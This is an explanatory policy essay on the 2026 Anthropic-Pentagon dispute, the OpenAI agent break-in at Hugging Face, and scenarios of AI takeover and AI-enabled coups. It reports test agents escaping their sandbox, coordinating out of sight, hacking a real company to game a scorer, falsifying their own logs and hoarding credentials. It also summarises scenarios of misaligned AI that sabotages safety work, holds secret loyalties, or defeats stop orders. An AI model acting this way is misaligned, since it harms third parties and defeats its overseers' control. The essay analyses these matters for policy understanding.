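The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it, but later dropped this claim. Anthropic had no such access. It could not see how the military used Claude or technically enforce its two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic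 to ensure the integrity of its models.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way by two votes to one. Its case concerned the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. The two judges held that weighing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

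*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. Every developer trains its own models and supplies the next versions, so the Pentagon could raise the same doubts about any AI supplier it has a dispute with. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns of "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives.

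Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the Pentagon cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. Soldiers do need to know that a system will work when they use it, and voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. But the Pentagon could have met this need by switching suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. The ban went further by also keeping other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

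On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether the June order continued the feud

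The California ruling makes it easier to believe that the Commerce Department was also punishing Anthropic. The June order was also much broader than its stated purpose. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, but he applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality.

Other evidence points to a real security concern. The warning came from Amazon, which had no part in the Pentagon dispute. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, while the Pentagon kept defending its own ban in court. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had accepted a Pentagon contract for classified work soon after Anthropic's refusal.

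Before threatening Anthropic with prosecution, officials had reportedly asked it to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and it had resisted. The fact that OpenAI got only a polite request is therefore weaker evidence of a grudge against Anthropic than it seems. The feud may explain why the government and Anthropic didn't trust each other enough to settle the matter quietly, but it does not explain why the government also wanted to slow down OpenAI, with which it had good relations.

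## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

A month after the June order took two models away from the company that built them, OpenAI lost control of its own models in a different way. It was testing AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the incident the most severe activity of this kind by its models so far.

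The agents were trying to pass the test, not to gain political power. They gained little power and soon lost it. But the break-in alarmed politicians and the AI industry, and some of the responses could shift more power than the agents did.

### Cheating on an exam

OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, so it gave them a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to leave notes for one another on a shared internal system, and then to reach the internet.

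OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review what happened. Forlini (2026) summarises their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages on this improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One model can run many agents at once, so these were not 1,200 different AIs. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part.

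The hardest problems caused most of the trouble. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up. They soon found a way to produce correct answers without solving the problems, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got those answers. METR and Redwood read the agents' step-by-step reasoning and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Agents also altered records of their own actions. Neither the attack nor the altered records could have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program checked only the answers.

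Some agents refused to take part. One read about the break-in on the board and called it "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on a real company, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO".

### Nine days to find the culprit

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
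| 5–8 July | OpenAI rebuilt the shared system, which cleared the message board, and agents set up a new one |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and spread through them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alarm at OpenAI led investigators to the company's own agents |
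| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring software flagged it. Its staff contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's networks, where they gained full control of a group of research computers before anyone stopped them.

As at Knight Capital, there had been warnings, but the team that saw the messages in May did not convey their significance to the people who handled the July outage. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI let the testing continue. The company already had a system that checked agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before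 the break-in.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. It gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, and its August report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had fired safety staff involved in the investigation. Three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI responded with a statement. Hugging Face's records independently confirm the attack, but outsiders know much less about what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand.

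### Whether the agents went rogue

Many writers called the agents "rogue", including Sherman (2026) in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. OpenAI prefers "misaligned", meaning the agents' actions did not serve the aims of their tasks.

Some facts support OpenAI's milder word. The company had told the agents to hack, let some of them reason for far longer than customers' models can, and switched off many of the usual safeguards. In a later experiment, a model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI restored the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. AI systems have also long found unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking.

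Some agents continued the attack even after writing that it was probably unauthorised. Others abandoned their own problems to work for what they called the "swarm". When OpenAI cleared the message board, the agents built another within days, adapting as a machine pursuing a goal would. OpenAI's engineers were not trying to outwit them, because they did not realise they were interrupting anything. The agents were "rogue" in the sense that they escaped OpenAI's control and did things the company did not want, but the word is misleading if it suggests that they planned to stay free or to rule anybody.

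The word "escape" fits some other incidents less well. That summer, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that Irregular, the company that ran Meta's test, denied that the model had escaped. Irregular had set up the test wrongly, which gave the model internet access.

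In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so they did not have to escape either. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities and tried to deceive a software project's maintainers. The institute stressed that the actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. In October it reported that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, so ignorance of this doesn't explain its behaviour.

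### How little power the agents gained

For a few days the agents had some power in Weber's sense, since they got into servers that Hugging Face wanted to keep them out of. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

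The agents used this access for the test, but some also began to collect credentials and other access that might be useful to the group, even if it did not help with their own problems. A system can therefore start gathering power as a means to a very narrow goal. OpenAI ended this by stopping the tests and locking away the research model.

OpenAI suffered the larger loss through its own response. It paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, which gave rivals some time to catch up. The Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* takes the pause as evidence that OpenAI did not exaggerate the incident for publicity, because a company would not normally delay its own products for that purpose. This argument assumes OpenAI gave the real reason for the pause. The setback did not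 last, and by December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was among the strongest models available to the public.

After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

To find out what the attackers had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from one launching it. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company's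 systems.

Supporters of open models used this to promote them. Less than a week after OpenAI's admission, Nvidia and dozens of other companies announced an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Delangue shared posts claiming that the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had defended Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten objects that GLM-5.2 only examined the logs after the agents had got what they wanted, and that it did not identify the culprit. Hugging Face profits when open models become more popular, so it had a reason to tell the story this way.

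The objection is right about the heroics, but Hugging Face did depend on American suppliers, which had unintentionally limited what it could learn about an attack on itself. Perrigo reports that the suppliers are so strict partly because the White House fears hostile countries will use their models for hacking. A supplier could fix the immediate problem by vetting defenders in advance and lifting the safeguards for them, but it would still decide who counted as a defender.

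Sherman uses the case to argue against a blanket ban on Chinese models. He accepts that such models might contain hidden flaws, but thinks a ban would have left an American company less able to respond to a break-in by an American model. Hugging Face might have found another open model that was good enough. Using GLM-5.2 made the company less dependent on China than a subscription would have, since it needs Z.ai only for newer versions.

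### The staff letter on slowing down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask any company to slow down.

By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed the open letter, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) relays an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed.

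The break-in was probably not the letter's main cause. The letter does not mention it, and instead warns that companies may soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a global pause, when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The break-in did seem to affect OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he says that OpenAI helped to shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down.

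An example with invented numbers shows why the signatories wanted a government involved. Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both race ahead and 12 if both slow down, because slower progress is safer. If only one slows down, it gains 5 and the other gains 15. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 10 each instead of 12.

Now suppose that inspectors catch a racing company half the time and fine it 8, an average cost of 4.

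| | The other company slows down | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from slowing down | 12 | 5 |
| Gain from racing, after the average fine | 11 | 6 |

Each company now prefers to slow down only if it expects the other to do the same. An average fine above 5 would make slowing down the better choice for each company whether or not the other does. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, thinks the letter is mainly meant to show the American companies that their rivals may also be willing to slow down. He thinks the tools its signatories want include a treaty with China and technology to verify that both countries obey it.

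A slowdown's effect on the concentration of power would depend on its design. A cap on the most advanced work would let weaker developers catch up with the leaders, while a rule that slowed everyone equally would keep the leaders ahead. Either way, whoever inspected the data centres would gain power over the companies.

So far the letter has not led to a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Bessent gives the administration's answer in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

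### The review framework that the White House kept private

On 4 August, officials met more than a dozen AI companies at the White House to go over the voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The break-in cannot be the framework's sole cause, because Trump had ordered officials in June to design it within 60 days. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing a draft by late July, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the recent escapes added urgency. That is plausible, but officials finished at about the time the order required.

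The framework's reported contents also suggest that the break-in did little to shape it. Officials told developers to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so this review would have missed it. Constantin writes that European rules may not cover that model either. One reported provision is relevant to the danger, however, because it would limit use of a model by the developer's own employees while the government examines it.

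Smaller developers complained that the government was making the rules with a few dominant companies. A person familiar with the meeting told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that the officials had not clearly defined which models it covered. Developers of open-weight models, which are exempt, were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

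Their complaint about secrecy is stronger than their fear about customers, because only companies that know the rules can prepare for them. But the exemption also spares open-weight developers any delay, and there is no good evidence yet that buyers treat a review as an endorsement. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not easily check how it was working.

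So far, the executive branch has most clearly gained power, adding advance reviews to the informal veto it already had over releases. But no single official was in charge of the reviews, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), so the administration's power was considerable but poorly organised.

### Bills, a lawsuit and subpoenas

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would put oversight of the most advanced AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack alarmed lawmakers, which may have helped the bill's sponsors. But one sponsor, Lori Trahan, was also responding to the secret framework, and argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The bill has not affected developers yet. If it passed, it would mainly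 move power from national security officials to civilian ones.

Large developers disagree about what Congress should do. OpenAI wants one national standard to replace state laws, which would save companies from following many different rules. Anthropic wants compulsory tests and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. Google has proposed a federally supervised, industry-backed body to check voluntary safety audits. This would leave companies with more influence over their inspectors than Anthropic's plan would.

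The companies' employees were asking for help to coordinate a slowdown, but the companies risked breaking the law if they agreed to one among themselves. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The break-in contributed to the lawsuit only indirectly, by prompting some of Altman's remarks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

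Public statements supporting a slowdown are weak evidence of a secret deal, particularly when the speakers are asking the government to act. The suit could still deter the largest developers from any joint safety measure by making their lawyers nervous. That would protect customers if a slowdown were a way to keep prices up. It would also make companies more dependent on the government, which could impose a common limit without needing them to agree on one.

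The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can already make companies hand over evidence. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission had begun its inquiry in the summer and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, so the attack on Hugging Face may have been one reason for the inquiry. It was probably not the only one, since the commission also asked about privacy policies, and Anthropic had safety incidents of its own. Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and change how it designs its models. If the inquiry does change those designs, a consumer protection agency will have gained influence over how advanced AI is built without any new law.

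## Scenarios in which advanced AI escapes human control

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI could end the attack by stopping its tests. In the scenarios that worry people most, nobody could stop the AI, because it would plan, hack and design weapons better than any human and would already run much of the economy and the armed forces. Nobody has built such a system, so the evidence about it consists of arguments, simple models and invented stories.

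The possible outcomes differ in whether the AI systems obey some human and whether one actor holds decisive power or several share it.

| | One actor holds decisive power | Several actors share it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI obeys some human** | A dictatorship by one person or a small group | A balance among human groups |
| **AI obeys no human** | Takeover by one AI or a coordinated group of AIs | Competing AIs that nobody directs |

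Both outcomes in the bottom row are forms of AI takeover, in which AI systems that no human directs hold decisive power. People who mainly fear a takeover want to stay in the top row, while people who mainly fear tyranny want to stay in the right-hand column. These aims can conflict, because a government that seized every AI company to keep the technology under human control would also be moving towards dictatorship.

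### The two endings of AI 2027

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 doing AI research at about 50 times human speed. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for completing tasks and for appearing honest, whether or not it is, and it ends up misaligned. It pursues AI progress and its own influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

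An older model, Agent-3, tests Agent-4 and finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. OpenBrain's human researchers set out their concerns in a memo, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. After the memo leaks, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, and the story then splits in two.

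In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps developing its AI. The US government deploys the AI throughout the armed forces and the administration, partly out of fear of China. The AI encourages this, though people mostly wanted to do it anyway. Once the AI has enough robots to manage without humans, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The company cuts the link that let copies of Agent-4 share their reasoning, catches the isolated copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the model down. It then builds weaker models that reason in plain English, so researchers can follow their reasoning and learn how to train trustworthy successors.

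To protect America's lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, to close five rival American projects and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. If the five projects had each held 6% and all other shares were tiny, the effective number of holders of computing power would fall from about 15 to about 4.

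The committee now consists of 10 to 20 executives and officials who jointly control the AI. All of them can read one another's conversations with it, so none can secretly use it to plot against the rest. They allow a mostly fair election in 2028. *AI 2027* leaves open whether they later surrender their power to Congress or keep it permanently.

Even in this ending, people keep control of AI only in the United States. DeepCent's model is misaligned and secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. In 2030 the Chinese government's AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress protests, and a coup follows. Most countries end up in a world government that the United States obviously controls. China's loss of control over its AI thus concentrates power in the United States.

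### What the endings assume

Both endings assume that AI automates AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. The takeover also requires that training produces dangerous aims, that the AI hides them well enough, and that leaders fear China more than their own AI. The slowdown depends on luck at other points. The committee would have tied if one member had voted differently. Researchers must also be able to trust what they read in the AI's reasoning, find a training method that works within months, and have enough computing power to regain the lead.

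AI 2027 says its race ending was written first, because that course seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending came from a later search for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point, and AI 2027 calls its technical assumptions optimistic. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, copies of a model coordinated without permission, which makes part of the story easier to believe, though their aim was much narrower.

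*AI 2027*'s authors have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. When it came out, their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a later update, which forecast that AI would code autonomously in the early 2030s and that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive in 2034. The forecasts then moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

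*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed about 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, superhuman coding, which the scenario expected in March 2027, would arrive between about mid-2027 and early 2028. It also lowers the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff, because applying improvements to AI software takes further training. A slower takeoff would give rivals and governments more time to react. These estimates don't test the scenario's political predictions, such as how a frightened committee would vote.

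### Why coups and AI takeovers work alike

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers must fight, officials must carry out orders and workers must keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Once AI can do their jobs, their refusal no longer limits whoever the AI obeys. A misaligned AI that could do these jobs would not need their cooperation either. *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the research, therefore says that its threat models apply largely "like-for-like" to AI takeover.

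In an AI-enabled coup, a small group of people seizes power using AI that obeys them. For example, a president might insist during a crisis that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without settling what they should do if his orders are illegal. The head of an AI company might replace the staff with obedient AI and tell it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next until an army bought AI that had it. A small group with much better hacking tools than anyone else might also seize control of an army's robots without having built them. The plotters would not need a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

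A ruler whose soldiers could not disobey would have escaped the guardianship dilemma that the sultans of Egypt faced. But developers who can make AI loyal to a person can probably also make it loyal to the law, and such AI might refuse illegal orders more reliably than soldiers do. Forethought recommends making AI loyal to the law, auditing it for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers.

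The law may be least clear during a constitutional crisis, when an AI army's choice to obey or refuse orders matters most. An AI army that always obeys removes the check that human soldiers provide. If it judges orders itself, it has a veto over the government, and people have to trust its judgment. Audits help against both coups and AI takeovers, but letting the AI refuse orders guards against ambitious rulers by giving it more discretion.

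### How one can lead to the other

Someone planning a coup would have to trust AI to carry it out and could not easily ask people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the plan. Forethought expects that a coup using AI that pretended to be loyal might succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself.

A misaligned AI with little power might also make the first move by offering ambitious people help against their rivals, gaining influence with each favour. Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of thousands of Native allies who had their own reasons to fight them, and those allies became Spanish subjects too. One participant in the discussion below *AI-enabled coups* imagines a leader who believes he is in charge while AI systems keep him on because he is useful in international politics. This would look like a dictatorship until he gave an order the systems had reason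 to resist.

AI that really obeyed a ruler at first could later stop. The ruler would want newer models, and each generation might help build the next. Any new model could have different aims, and by then the ruler might have dismissed the engineers and officers who could have noticed.

Fear of AI takeover can also make it easier for humans to establish a dictatorship. In *AI 2027*, worries about Agent-4 help the government justify the committee that later controls everything.

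Another participant in the discussion argued that a coup might be good for humanity if it prevented something worse. Suppose an AI takeover does 100 units of harm and a human one does 10. A coup that rules out AI takeover then reduces expected harm whenever the chance of AI takeover would otherwise exceed 10%. Someone replied that if AI seizes a country and hands it to the plotter, it is probably obedient, so the danger of AI takeover was probably low already. If it was 5%, the coup did 10 units of harm to avoid an expected 5. This reply is only partly reassuring, because a misaligned AI might also hand over power while a human ruler was useful to it.

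### From running the computers to holding office

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) examines the steps between controlling computers and governing a country. It begins with an imaginary military computing system run by five AI agents. Sahoo and Shenk analysed this scenario by hand and ran no experiments. In the scenario, the government has ordered a dangerous program to be stopped. Following its own rules, a scheduling agent classifies the program as critical and creates a standby copy, which the order does not cover. Another agent, also following its own rules, starts the copy because it is responsible for keeping critical services running.

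Another route needs three agents. A planning agent marks the program as critical, and a cyber-defence agent flags that the official who gave the order to stop the program is missing from the command list, which cancels the order. A continuity agent then restarts the program.

Five agents can form 2⁵ − 1 = 31 different groups, counting single agents. Ten of these groups can defeat the order. Eight of them include both the scheduler and the continuity agent, and the other two can use only the three-agent route. No agent can defeat the order alone from the normal starting state, so an inspector who tested each agent separately from that state would miss the problem.

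Sahoo and Shenk then trace how such a failure could grow into a change of regime.

| Stage | What happens | Result if it stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Agencies deploy agents that share models and memory | A hidden risk |
| Crisis delegation | Officials approve emergency powers one at a time | Reversible if the powers expire |
| Composition | The powers combine, and nobody can independently verify a stop order | The government may have lost control without knowing it |
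| Discovery | The government tries to stop a program | A serious incident if recovery works |
| Institutional use | Officials stop giving orders the system would reject, or an incumbent turns it on rivals | Captured institutions or a more authoritarian government |
| Seizure | A group presents its rule as settled, and armed units comply | A coup attempt, or a coup if it displaces the executive |
| Rewriting the rules | The new rulers make emergency arrangements permanent | A new regime |

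The first four stages could happen by accident. Later stages require people in government to decide to comply, and a seizure of power also requires armed organisations and some claim to legitimacy. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that these later steps don't happen without a human political project. During Turkey's attempted coup in 2016, the president could still reach the public and dispute the plotters' claim to have won.

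This is a good argument against the idea that whoever hacks the data centres rules the country, but it holds only while people staff the ministries and barracks. Davidson and his co-authors worry about what happens once AI has replaced those people. How far a state has automated its army and civil service may therefore matter more than who owns its computers.

### Sharing power among people or among AIs

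A treaty could create a balance among human groups. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a July plan for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the major world powers. Under the plan, several companies in several countries would develop AI over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

The parties would have to check that nobody was cheating. *AI 2027* considers two ways to do this. Inspectors could check that AI chips are switched off, which is reliable but very expensive, or the chips could be fitted with devices that report what they are doing. A hidden data centre with 5% of the old computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. Such research would matter little at first, but over time would favour whichever side was better at hiding chips. In the scenario, neither government trusts the other enough, so they do nothing.

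Power might also stay spread out without a treaty. In *A Bright Winter*, a scenario by the European think tank CFG, AI progress reaches a limit and people turn to small, cheap models that run locally. Progress in 2026 shows little sign of such a limit.

In the remaining scenario, several AIs escape human control and compete. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) describes a world in which the leading company, OpenBrain, has two strong competitors only a month behind it. This is closer to today's industry than a world with a single dominant company. Rival AIs might expose one another's plots or need human allies.

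AIs might also cooperate against people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales suggests that this would depend on whether they can reason well enough to cooperate, whether humans have anything to offer them, and whether they can cooperate more easily with one another than with us. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the American and Chinese AIs don't trust each other, so they design a third AI to enforce their bargain, along with chips that can run only that AI. If such agreements are possible, competing AIs could become a coordinated group.

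### Losing power step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power without a coup or an AI rebellion. It begins with the economy, using the United States as an example, where wages make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Companies supply what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, less money goes to workers. Companies that keep close human oversight lose business to competitors that don't, and people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take.

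People might get richer for a time even as they lose control of the economy. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share people control falls from 100% to 20%. They would have twice as much as before, but most of the economy would no longer serve them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities.

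Culture also changes as AI replaces human artists and even companions. Companies that profit from the change have a reason to spend some of their new wealth on making it more acceptable to the public.

The state then has less reason to resist. A government funded by taxes on AI profits rather than its citizens' labour has little incentive to keep them represented, and AI gives it better ways to influence them. Voters might normally use the state to protect their incomes, but wealthy AI companies are lobbying it at the same time. Even brutal regimes in the past needed human workers and soldiers, and eventually collapsed if they could not meet people's basic needs. AI could remove that limit. AI-enabled coups rely on a similar mechanism, but here the shift in power can happen without anyone planning it.

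One objection is that earlier machines created new jobs as they destroyed old ones, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may be able to do the new jobs too. A harder objection to answer is that AI that obeys its owners gives power to them, not to machines. Shareholders would then rule, or citizens could own the AI through a public fund. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to oversee, and that owners who tried would lose out to competitors. That is plausible in a close race, but a company or country with a comfortable lead could keep people involved without falling behind.

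A government that stops depending on its citizens' taxes does not always neglect them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, although it still needed its people as soldiers and officials. The argument for gradual disempowerment is therefore stronger as a warning about incentives than as a prediction that the loss would be permanent. Gradual disempowerment also does not fit neatly into any one of the four outcomes in the table, because every AI could obey somebody while nobody directed the overall result.

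### Whether powerful AI must disempower people

Bales points out that showing AI will become powerful is not enough to show that people will lose power. He distinguishes three ways in which they might:

- **Domination:** AI has illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the team too, but with the players' consent and for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example by getting food and shelter or forming friendships.
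- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity as a whole loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

People can lose power and still live comfortably. If the committee in *AI 2027* keeps its power, most people live comfortably and humans still shape the future, but a few humans dominate everyone else. Relative disempowerment could disenfranchise humanity while leaving people well fed. The race ending in *AI 2027* is the only one of these scenarios in which people lose everything, because everyone dies.

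Bales thinks AI systems would plausibly gain at least the ability to dominate people if they were numerous, highly capable and in control of crucial military and economic systems. It is less clear whether they would use that ability. Depriving people everywhere of the means to live well would take far more power than coercing some of them. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and he considers the case for expecting such AI speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. An AI's aims are therefore very important, because they could determine whether it uses power it already has, and developers cannot yet reliably control those aims.

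### Handing over power on purpose

People may also give AI power deliberately. Unlike an operator that has lost control, they may still be able to take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Eisenhower's advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons was dangerous, but it lapsed once they could reach the president again.

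People can lose control of an AI after willingly giving it autonomy. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, they hand autonomy to an AI that seems trustworthy, and discover that it is untrustworthy when they can no longer take the autonomy back.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly debated whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Altman argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

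Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Some employees' opinions are not a company's policy, and Anthropic's competitors had a commercial reason to present themselves as defenders of human control. Amodei's distinction is reasonable for a single car but less clear for thousands of decisions about hiring, lending, policing and defence, which together make up much of governing. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could give up control of society this way without deciding to.

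The argument for handing control to a superintelligence is that it might make better decisions than people, leading to fewer wars and less poverty. But the company that built it would have no authority to hand over everyone else's decisions. Voters could consent, though they would probably want the AI's advice on whether to do so. In *AI 2027*, some people object even to asking for that advice, because such a persuasive system would in effect be making the choice itself.

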